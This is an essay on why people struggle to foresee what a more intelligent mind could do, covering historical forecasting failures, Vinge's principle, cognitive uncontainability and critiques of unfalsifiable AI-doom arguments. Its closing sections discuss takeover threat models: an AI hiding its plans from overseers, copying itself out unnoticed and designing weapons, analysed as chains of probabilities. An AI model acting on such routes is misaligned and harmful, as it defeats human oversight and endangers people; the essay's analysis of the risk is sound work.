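On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 34 times the energy of the proton that caused it, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the experiment used about three million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford was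 right that this method would not produce power, but he mistakenly ruled out every other method too. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the possibility more seriously and warned a senior British official to watch it.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech. Soon afterwards, he realised that if a neutron split a nucleus and the nucleus released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on, without anyone having to fire more particles. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, although he did not know of any element that would behave this way. He tried the wrong elements for years and had nearly given up when chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium.

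Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted fellow physicist Enrico Fermi to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. As Szilard later told it, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Less than four years later, Fermi led the team that started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

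The outcome was hard to guess because it depended on a single number, the average number of further splits that each split causes. At 0.99, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing within a thousand steps, while at 1.01 it grows about 20,000-fold. In early 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, so Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was not absurd. The fact that the reaction turned out to be possible does not show that his estimate was wrong, since things with a ten per cent chance do happen. Fermi had also imagined a chain reaction, as he was the one explaining how it might work.

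### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, a science-fiction writer who had also worked on radar, sorted such mistakes into two kinds in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see the conclusion they lead to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but doesn't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

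| Forecaster | Had people thought of it? | Was the necessary knowledge available? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte | Probably not | Only hints of it | Imagination |
| Newcomb | Yes, since antiquity | Yes | Nerve |
| Rutherford | Yes | No | Imagination |
| Fermi | Yes, he explained it himself | Not yet | Arguably neither |

Clarke's clearest example of a failure of nerve is a 1926 calculation by Professor A. W. Bickerton. Bickerton worked out that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting anything to the Moon was basically impossible. Clarke replied that kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy than nitroglycerine, and that the fuel does not have to escape, because a rocket can burn many kilograms of it near the Earth to send up one kilogram of cargo. In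 1941 J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for each pound of cargo, when the correct figure was about one ton.

Failures of nerve show that experts can be far too confident that something is impossible. For the ceiling claim, this is a reason to distrust arguments that a machine could not do something that physics allows. But failures of nerve are poor evidence that we cannot list what a machine might do, since enthusiasts had already predicted the invention and often worked out how to make it. Only failures of imagination leave gaps in the list, and some supposed examples of those are doubtful. Rutherford, for example, was arguing against people who expected atomic power, and H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914.

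Clarke also made lists of expected and unexpected inventions, which Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reprints in full. These are some of the entries:

| Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|
| Flying machines | X-rays |
| Submarines | Nuclear energy |
| Spaceships | Radio and television |
| Transmutation | Photography |
| Immortality | Lasers |
| Telepathy | Finding out what stars are made of |

According to Clarke, Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci would soon have understood a helicopter or a steam turbine, but nobody born before the twentieth century could have understood a nuclear reactor, however intelligent they were. X-rays are his best example. He says that even the most daring prophet had not suggested looking inside a living body before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and that the great physicist Lord Kelvin then called them a hoax.

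Clarke's lists of expected and unexpected inventions are less reliable than they look. In *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly notes that Clarke did not search old books for earlier mentions of each invention. Clarke seems to have asked whether it would perplex a brilliant person from the past. A search would find Wells on nuclear energy and an 1892 article in which the chemist William Crookes predicted wireless telegraphy. Kelly thinks that people expect an invention when they can picture it by analogy with something familiar, such as a carriage without a horse. The surprising inventions tend to depend on invisible forces.

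### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky and others working on AI safety often use the air conditioner as an example. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house by bringing in cold water from a river and running it over the surfaces. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would work. Arbital calls an agent with options of this kind strongly cognitively uncontainable, meaning that we would not recognise that its solution would work even if we saw it beforehand.

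An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a loop. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and the vapour gives up its heat outside the house and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure part of the loop, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and takes in heat from the room. To see why this cools a house, a person has to know how pressure affects temperature and boiling, and how electricity can drive a motor, and they could not learn those facts by studying the sketch.

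The example is stronger than most of the historical cases because nobody in it is stubborn or careless. But it slightly underestimates what people in the eleventh century could have worked out. People in hot countries already kept water cool in porous clay jars, which work because some of the water seeps through and evaporates. Someone who knew this might have guessed what the cold half of the loop did, but not what the compressor was for.

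Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the tenth century had tried to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth. Many would have set it too high, because they believed in magic and in turning lead into gold. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon wrote of chariots without animals, ships without rowers and machines that beat the air like birds. A medieval list of possible powers would have included flight, invisibility and conversations with the dead, but not X-rays. So people without the right physics may miss real possibilities and have no way to rule out false ones.

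### Confident forecasts that were too high

Writers choose these stories because the forecasters were wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often experts are wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Nobody has built one since, but the decision seldom appears in collections of expert predictions. To estimate how reliable expert predictions are, we would have to count the correct ones too.

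Many well-known forecasts also expected too much. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said electricity might become too cheap to meter. Clarke's own timetable, as tinerj copied it onto a pilots' forum, lists fusion power for 1990. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, notes that the ocean mining and undersea colonies that forecasters in the 1960s expected had not appeared either.

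Clarke expected too little of rockets and too much of fusion, though both were in his own field of interest. His 1947 novel *Prelude to Space* put the first Moon landing in 1978, a date that seemed wildly optimistic when he wrote it but was nine years too late.

Forecasters have also described some inventions correctly long before anyone built them. In 1945 Clarke published a design for relaying radio signals by satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, and engineers had such satellites working within 20 years. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Both men worked out what established physics allowed. This method works well for predicting what is possible, but much less well for predicting dates and costs.

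### A scored list of 100 forecasts

A fairer test is to score every forecast on a long list made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one so odd that they wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

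About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included widespread use of computers in business, television broadcast by satellite straight to homes, and cheap worldwide communication, perhaps through "light pipes", which we now call optical fibres. The worst included months of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were good, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

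*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They would have bet on a second list of less likely innovations at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought that everything on the main list was more likely than that. If this reading is right, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

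Muehlhauser draws only cautious conclusions, because many of the forecasts were vague and the experts often disagreed about whether one had come true. Nobody asked other people in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we also don't know how hard they were to judge. Kahn and Wiener wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Albright's experts also scored only what was on the list, not what was missing from it. To test the claim that capabilities cannot be foreseen, someone would have to ask people who had not seen the list to choose the important inventions of 1967 to 2000, then count how many of them Kahn and Wiener had left out. Without such a count, the test mainly shows that experts who try to list future technology include many things that do not happen.

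The economist Kay thinks that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. Forecasters seem to assume that whatever is advancing quickly will continue to do so. In a 2016 Goodreads review of Clarke's book, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly linked its mistakes to the excitement about physics in the 1950s. If this habit is common, people today may expect too much of what AI seems close to doing and too little of everything else.

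### New laws and new designs

An air conditioner would baffle someone from the eleventh century because they don't know the physics behind it. Whether a superintelligence could baffle us in the same way depends partly on how much physics we have yet to discover. *Strong uncontainability*, on the Alignment Forum, raises this question and asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

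Physicists know that their theories are incomplete. They have no accepted theory of gravity at the smallest scales and do not know what dark matter is. In 1890, by contrast, nobody could explain basic facts about ordinary matter, such as why the Sun shines, why copper conducts electricity or why sodium glows yellow. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the laws governing everyday life are now completely known, because experiments would already have found any unknown particle or force that affected ordinary atoms strongly enough to be useful.

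Similar claims have turned out to be premature. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the underlying principles of physics seemed firmly established, and Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. Carroll has better grounds than Michelson did, because modern experiments have searched much more thoroughly and physicists have a theory of how thorough the search was. A post on the Alignment Forum also accepts that some limits are secure, such as the impossibility of turning lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, which even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to do.

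Alignment Forum suggests that the absence of alien visitors is also some evidence against faster-than-light travel. If the laws of physics allowed it, civilisations from a much larger part of the universe could have reached us by now, and it would be even stranger that we have seen none. The argument is weak because there may be no such civilisations, and it applies only to powers whose effects we would notice from far away.

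Surprises do not require new laws, however. Many past inventions used physics that people had known for decades.

| Invention | Physics it needed | First working example |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray image | X-rays, discovered in 1895 | 1895 |
| Nuclear reactor | Splitting of uranium, 1938 | 1942 |
| Laser | Light that triggers more light, predicted in 1917 | 1960 |
| Moon rocket | Newton's laws of motion and gravity, 1687 | 1969 |

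The first two followed quickly after the discovery. For the other two, people knew the relevant laws but lacked a design, or the materials and money to build it. Clarke listed lasers among the unexpected inventions even though Einstein had published the main principle 43 years before anyone built one.

Known laws allow far more designs than anyone could examine. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. A short protein of 100 links could have 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Nearly all of these would be useless, but nobody knows what the best of the others could do. Physicists also failed to predict the superconductors discovered in 1986, which work at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, although they had known the basic laws governing their electrons for 60 years.

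The air-conditioner example is probably misleading about physics and a better guide to biology, materials and human behaviour. An engineer today could usually calculate from the plans of an unfamiliar engine whether it would work. A biologist often could not tell from the sequence of an unfamiliar protein what it would do to a patient, and a psychologist would find it harder still to judge whether an unusual message would persuade a particular person. Alignment Forum also lists human psychology as a field where many pathways are still unknown and past discoveries have often been surprising.

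### What the later engineers had

The analogy compares a greater mind with the engineers of a later century, but those engineers did not have better brains than their predecessors. Ibn al-Haytham, who transformed the study of optics in eleventh-century Cairo, was surely as intelligent as most people who design air conditioners. They can do what he could not because they inherited 900 years of other people's experiments, along with steel, copper wire and a power supply.

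Alignment Forum argues that the case is stronger because both sides were human. If people can be so far ahead of others who were just as intelligent, a mind that is also more intelligent should be able to get further ahead. That would follow if the mind also had the experiments and the time. If it had only the intelligence, we could learn little from history, because we have no past case in which only intelligence increased.

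Kirchhoff refuted in principle Comte's 1835 prediction that we would never know what stars are made of. But according to Hearnshaw, astronomers could not measure how much of each element a star contains until about a century after that prediction. They first needed the discovery of the electron, quantum theory, a theory of how heat strips electrons from atoms, years of laboratory measurements, photographic plates and much better instruments. Dozens of people in several countries contributed. In 1925 Cecilia Payne found that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, then doubted her result, perhaps because a senior astronomer advised her to. A single brilliant thinker in 1835, with only the observations of the time, could not have worked all this out.

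Parts of it could have come sooner, though. Léon Foucault noticed in 1849 that the dark lines in sunlight matched the bright ones from a laboratory source, ten years before Kirchhoff saw what that implied. Fermi's team fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but nobody tested her suggestion, and fission was not discovered until 1938. A better mind could have saved ten years in the first case and four in the second without any new equipment.

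Unlike a medieval genius working alone, a superintelligence would start with everything people have published. If it could run dozens of copies of itself, it might replace the astronomers as well as the thinker, but it would still need the instruments and the measurements. An AI system with its own laboratories would therefore be much more like the later engineers than one that could only think about existing results.

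## Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

The failures of past forecasters suggest that people would struggle to foresee what a much more intelligent mind could do. An argument about chess supports a similar conclusion without relying on history. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in your position. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

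This is Vinge's principle, named after Vernor Vinge because he had trouble writing about a character cleverer than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds two conditions. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses. The predictor must also work without a machine's help, since anyone with a second computer could run a copy of Deep Blue to see its next move.

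Vinge's principle has to be about predictors with limited time. One reader objected, much as Aaronson does, that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict its moves. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who examined one a second would need more than 1,000 years to predict a move that took it three minutes.

Novelists can write characters smarter than themselves by taking more time over a problem than the character does. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* mentions Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes a faster mind easier to write about than a qualitatively better one, and it should be easier to predict for the same reason. Given a month, a team of people might work out what a machine that thought like them, only faster, had decided in a minute, but in a contest their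 answer would come too late. Forecasters also can't choose a problem they already know how to solve, as novelists can.

Predicting most of a player's moves is much easier than predicting all of them. When one player captures a queen, even a beginner can often guess that the other will recapture. An observer with a 95% chance of predicting each of Deep Blue's moves would predict every move of a 40-move game only about 13% of the time. The observer would miss two moves in an average game, and those two could decide the result.

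### Knowing the result but not the moves

People can sometimes predict the result of a process better than any of its steps. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as the state of mind in which we become less sure of an intelligent system's actions and more sure of the outcome.

In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, an amateur watches the world champion, Garry Kasparov, play a weaker grandmaster called Mr G. The amateur can only guess the best move in each position, and would make the same guess whichever player was about to move. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the amateur's forecast of any move, though it does change the forecast of who will win.

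Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport. If the route has 20 junctions with three exits each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. A visitor who does not know the city cannot predict even one turn, but can still predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, the visitor has to assume that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads.

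A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in this, because a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat keeps correcting it towards a target, which takes very little intelligence. The forecast fails when the night is too cold for the heater, just as it does when the road to the airport is flooded.

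Another commenter pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the table, even though nobody can predict its path. But someone who knew how likely the ball was to go left or right at each bounce could calculate that it would reach the bottom. In chess, however, the odds an observer gives each move are not enough to predict the winner.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer who knows little about chess has to estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. There are 20 at the start of a game, and the observer can give each a 5% chance. These probabilities are well calibrated, because Deep Blue will play one of the 20 moves, but they are not informative. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities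 to both players' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which will soon give away its queen.

A combination lock shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a locksmith knows the three-digit combination and a burglar is guessing. An onlooker who doesn't know the combination would give each digit a 10% chance of being dialled next, whoever was at the lock. But the locksmith will certainly open it, while the burglar has one chance in 1,000. The onlooker's odds on each digit don't reflect the fact that the locksmith's choices match the combination.

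An onlooker who doesn't know which chess moves are good could work it out from the rules, given unlimited computing power. Someone who knows every logical consequence of what they know is logically omniscient. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but once he does, he always knows what pressing a button would do.

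If a logically omniscient observer thought Deep Blue was equally likely to play any legal move in every position, they could multiply these odds through every possible game. They would have to conclude that Deep Blue would lose as often as RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. People cannot do this calculation, so they can reasonably be unsure which moves are good yet confident that Deep Blue will find them.

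The observer should also react differently to unexpected moves from the two players. Suppose the observer thinks a rook move loses a pawn and gives it only a 1% chance of being played. If RandomBlue plays it, the lottery has produced a bad move, and the observer can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue has compared it with the alternatives and rated it highest. The observer may have overrated some of the alternatives, but probably not all of them, so the rook move is probably better than it looked and the observer's chances of winning are worse.

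Kasparov may have confused the two cases in the first game of the 1997 match. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of Deep Blue's designers said that a glitch stopped the machine from choosing a move it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov took the random move for deep strategy. He won the game but lost the match. The writer Nate Silver argues that the move badly shook his confidence, though Andy Boyd of the University of Houston thinks nobody will ever fully know how it affected his play.

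Whether a surprising move is more likely to be brilliant or a mistake depends on how often the player makes mistakes. If a program makes a brilliant surprising move once in 50 moves and a senseless one once in 5,000, a surprising move is 100 times as likely to be brilliant. If it makes senseless moves once in 50 as well, the two are equally likely. After AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol twice, Yudkowsky pointed to games that had looked even to human players but that AlphaGo won (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). He later added that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated his analysis.

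### Options that people cannot list

Vinge's principle is about which option an agent will choose. In chess, people at least know what the options are. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot effectively imagine or search through the things it might do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who the people are and where it is acting. Within the game, a modern chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over.

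In strong cognitive uncontainability, as in the air-conditioner case, the agent uses facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise that its solution works.

Both forms are more likely in a rich domain. *Rich domain* requires that the possible strategies be too numerous and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and that the known rules not let people easily rule out particular outcomes. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one of these conditions.

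The two definitions differ on chess. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes real chess, where a player could bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, from "logical" chess, where only the board, the players and the rules exist. He says only real chess is rich, while AISafety.info uses chess as an example of a game with too many strategies to search.

| Task | Too many strategies to search? | Could unknown facts matter? | What people can foresee |
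|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, by the rules | No | No | Everything that matters |
| Chess, by the rules | Yes | No | That every move will be legal, some of the obvious moves and, if one player is much stronger, the likely winner |
| Making a supermarket more profitable | Yes | Yes | Some of the likely plans |

A manager trying to make a supermarket more profitable would think of prices, suppliers and advertising. A more able planner might arrange the shelves in a way nobody had tried. If the manager could see why this might work after hearing the idea, the planner would be uncontainable only in the ordinary sense. If the planner instead discovered a harmless coating that kept strawberries fresh for a month, a manager who saw only its chemical formula would have no reason to buy it, and the planner would be uncontainable in the strong sense.

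A chess novice may mistake a winning queen sacrifice for a blunder. This is not a case of the strong form, because the novice knows all the rules and needs no other facts about the game to confirm that the sacrifice wins, only enough time to follow every reply.

Arbital counts a problem as rich only if more thinking leads to gradually better answers, which excludes some problems with a large number of options. In guessing a random password, for example, one wrong guess is no closer than another, so a very intelligent agent might do no better than a person. By AISafety.info's test, a domain must be rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. A domain can still be rich when people have stopped finding them. Professional Go players hardly improved for decades before AlphaGo, although they had a great deal left to discover.

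Even in noughts and crosses, a player in the real world can do more than make moves on the board. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, a program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but a real experiment has produced a radio by accident. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitated natural selection to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal. One circuit that scored well was in fact a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers.

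The program that designed it contained no knowledge of radio. It varied the circuits at random and kept the ones that did best, so it tried arrangements no engineer would have considered. Arbital suggests that most stories about AI programs doing surprising things are similar, because a program can search where people find it hard to look, even if it is less able overall. A machine can therefore surprise people without being more intelligent than they are.

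### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that nobody can predict the decisions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. He uses a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
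4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy limits the conclusion to prediction that is precise and consistent. Correctly predicting 99 of a machine's 100 decisions would not contradict the proof, because the machine's superiority might lie in the remaining one. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and compares them with forecasts in physics, where people know that ice will melt in a warm room without knowing what each molecule will do. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose every detail can be learned only by running them step by step. They found that they could still predict the large-scale behavior of some of them.

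Someone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence may not be as intelligent as it is. If the superintelligence truthfully announced its plans every morning, a child could predict what it would do that day. If its designers had managed to make it stop whenever someone pressed a button, they could predict that decision every time. The proof applies only to people who have to work out all of a machine's decisions for themselves, so it leaves open whether designers could make the most important decisions predictable.

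Yampolskiy proposes estimating how surprising an agent will be from the difference in intelligence between it and the observer. This cannot be right for every task, since no difference in intelligence would let a machine surprise a good player of noughts and crosses by winning. He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. The proof alone does not establish this, because a machine is safe if nothing it can do is harmful, and people may be able to show that without knowing what it will do. For example, a novice can know that a chess program's next move will not hurt anyone without being able to predict the move. Establishing safety is much harder in a rich domain, because people do not have a complete list of what the machine can do.

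### Finding an answer and checking it

People can often recognise a solution that they could not have produced. Suppose someone has 40 different numbers and wants to find a group that adds up to one million. There are about a trillion groups to try, but anyone can check a proposed group by adding up at most 40 numbers. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the class whose proposed answers it can check quickly NP. If P is not equal to NP, as conjectured, some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

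Vinge's principle implies that a weaker player could not have found all of a stronger player's moves, but the weaker player might still see why many of them are good. For example, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned to use some ideas they had not thought of themselves.

Checking a plan is harder when an opponent can respond. To verify that White can force checkmate in three moves, someone has to consider every reply Black could make. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, White needs an answer to 900 lines of play. For checkmate in ten moves, the number is about 20 trillion. Real positions usually allow shortcuts, but a plan for a business or a war is harder to check because nobody has a list of the ways other people could respond.

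It is also easier to confirm that a plan achieves its aim than that it has no other effects. A field trial can show that a new pesticide kills beetles, but no single trial can show that it is harmless to every other living thing. A great advantage of testing is that people don't need to understand a solution to test it. But testing is safe only if a failure would cause limited damage, so it works better for a pesticide on one field than for a plan to change the climate.

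Work in mathematics is unusually easy to check. *The Curiously Playable Universe* argues that AI's recent successes there owe a lot to a century of human work that made large parts of mathematics resemble board games, with legal moves and a way to verify success. Few plans for running a company or a country can be checked in a similar way.

### What stays predictable

Vinge's principle leaves room for several kinds of prediction about a more intelligent agent. Each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

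| Prediction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| It will achieve a known goal | People have identified the goal correctly, it is achievable, and no equally able opponent stands in the way |
| It will not make mistakes that people can foresee | It is at least as good as people at every part of the task |
| It will seek things that are useful for many goals, such as energy | It plans ahead, and its own goals are ones that these things would serve |
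| It will obey the known laws of physics | Those laws are correct in the situations where it acts |

Deep Blue's programmers could be sure of its goal because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. When people do not know an agent's goal, Arbital suggests finding a simple description of what its past actions have brought about, and expecting its future actions to bring about the same thing. This prediction can fail when circumstances change. For example, a taxi driver may have gone to the airport every morning for a month only because his passengers had flights to catch, and he would drive elsewhere if his next passenger asked him to.

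An agent can be better than people overall and still make mistakes they can foresee. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but Kellin Pelrine could predict that it would fail to protect a large group of its stones as he surrounded it. He used this weakness to win nearly all of their games, though anyone who knew only that KataGo was superhuman would have expected him to lose.

The prediction about energy comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will often want the same things along the way. Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that its makers wanted to move electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. That guess is reasonable for a machine of that size. It would be less reasonable to expect an agent to want more power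 if its only goal were to add up one column of figures, since another power station would hardly help.

Yampolskiy quotes a comment Bostrom made on Vinge's essay, in which Bostrom felt confident predicting that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom thought we might foresee much more by asking what values its creators would have, because a sufficiently powerful machine would arrange the world to suit the values they gave it. This assumes that the creators can give a machine the values they intend, and MIRI expects them to fail.

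The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, recommends using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. Predictions of this kind are the safest because they require no knowledge of the agent's goals or abilities. But they are of limited use in preparing for a conflict, since almost every plan people might worry about is compatible with physics. Predicting that the agent will win is more informative, but it doesn't help much with defence either, because someone who knows only that Deep Blue will win doesn't know which piece to protect.

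## Arguing from capabilities that nobody can describe

If people cannot list what a superintelligence could do, anyone who argues about its powers has to appeal to abilities that nobody can describe, and such arguments are hard to answer. A sceptic might doubt that a machine could make a new virus without a laboratory, and a believer might reply that a much greater mind would find a way. If the sceptic then doubts that the machine could trick a laboratory into helping, or hide its plans from the engineers watching it, the believer can give the same reply each time.

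The reply is not evidence, because the believer could give it even if no machine could ever do these things. It also supports opposite conclusions equally well. If a greater mind would find a way to destroy humanity, a greater mind on humanity's side would presumably find a way to prevent that.

### The objection that nobody can test the claim

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, raised this problem in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton in a Cambridge chapel. The phone plays a film and some church music, then shows Newton his own copy of the *Principia*. Newton understood light better than almost anyone of his time, but Brooks thinks he could not explain the phone even roughly, and so could not guess its limits. A prism works forever, so Newton might expect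 the phone to work forever without recharging. Since it makes light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold.

Brooks concludes that once an imagined technology is this far beyond what we understand, nobody can refute any claim about it. When others told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, he answered that this was not an argument. He is right that "nothing in the universe is without limit," but a limit can still be far above the human level. His story also supports the claim that our foresight is limited, since even Newton cannot tell what the phone will do. It counts against people who argue as if a technology had no limits because they can't see what the limits are.

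But Newton would soon have learned some of the phone's limits. Its battery would have run down within a day or two, and he could have tried the phone on a piece of lead. Claims about a magical technology are hard to test mainly when nobody has one to experiment with.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent machines will do, and nothing about earlier systems. They compare the theory to theology because it uses long chains of abstract reasoning to describe immensely powerful beings that do not exist. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say critics have told them that what they are doing will destroy the world.

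Barnett and colleagues mainly target the theory of what machines would want. Their complaint applies less to the ceiling claim, which leads us to expect that existing systems will beat the best people at many tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. But it applies fully to anyone who defends a particular feat by saying that a greater mind would manage it. When their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to counting only empirical evidence. Unlike a parable, a calculation from well-tested physics is also evidence, even if nobody has built the machine it describes.

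No number of failures can refute the claim that some method would work, because there may always be another method. Yudkowsky points out that the opposite claim is much riskier. Someone who says a thing cannot be done is making a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one success refutes it. Sceptics can avoid this risk, though, by deciding after each success that the task never required real intelligence. Both sides would do better to say in advance what would change their minds.

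A claim that nobody can check yet may still be true, but it is a poor basis for near-certainty. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, using parish death records that anyone who doubted him could also add up.

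### Why detailed stories persuade

A writer can avoid being vague by telling a detailed story. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on an AI named Sable, which, in Kraus's summary, steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Readers can at least dispute the story, but each new detail makes it less probable, even if it also makes it more convincing.

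Suppose that to seize power, an AI must copy itself to an outside computer, earn money, rent more computers, design a weapon and get someone to build it. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The plan would probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, a rule that *What are the odds?* (2025) applies to arguments about AI and human survival. This can change the answer considerably. A machine that had copied itself without anyone noticing would have shown it was good at avoiding detection, so each later step might have a 95% chance. The chance of completing all five would then be 0.8 × 0.95^4, or about 65%.

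People often get such judgements wrong. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, 88 students read a description of Linda, a socially concerned philosophy graduate, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

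The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. But in another experiment, 125 students chose a sequence and could win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and this group gave significantly higher probabilities. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

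Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky notes that someone may call a technology safe because it has five safeguards, even though the failure of any one would be fatal. If each safeguard were 80% reliable and they failed independently, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

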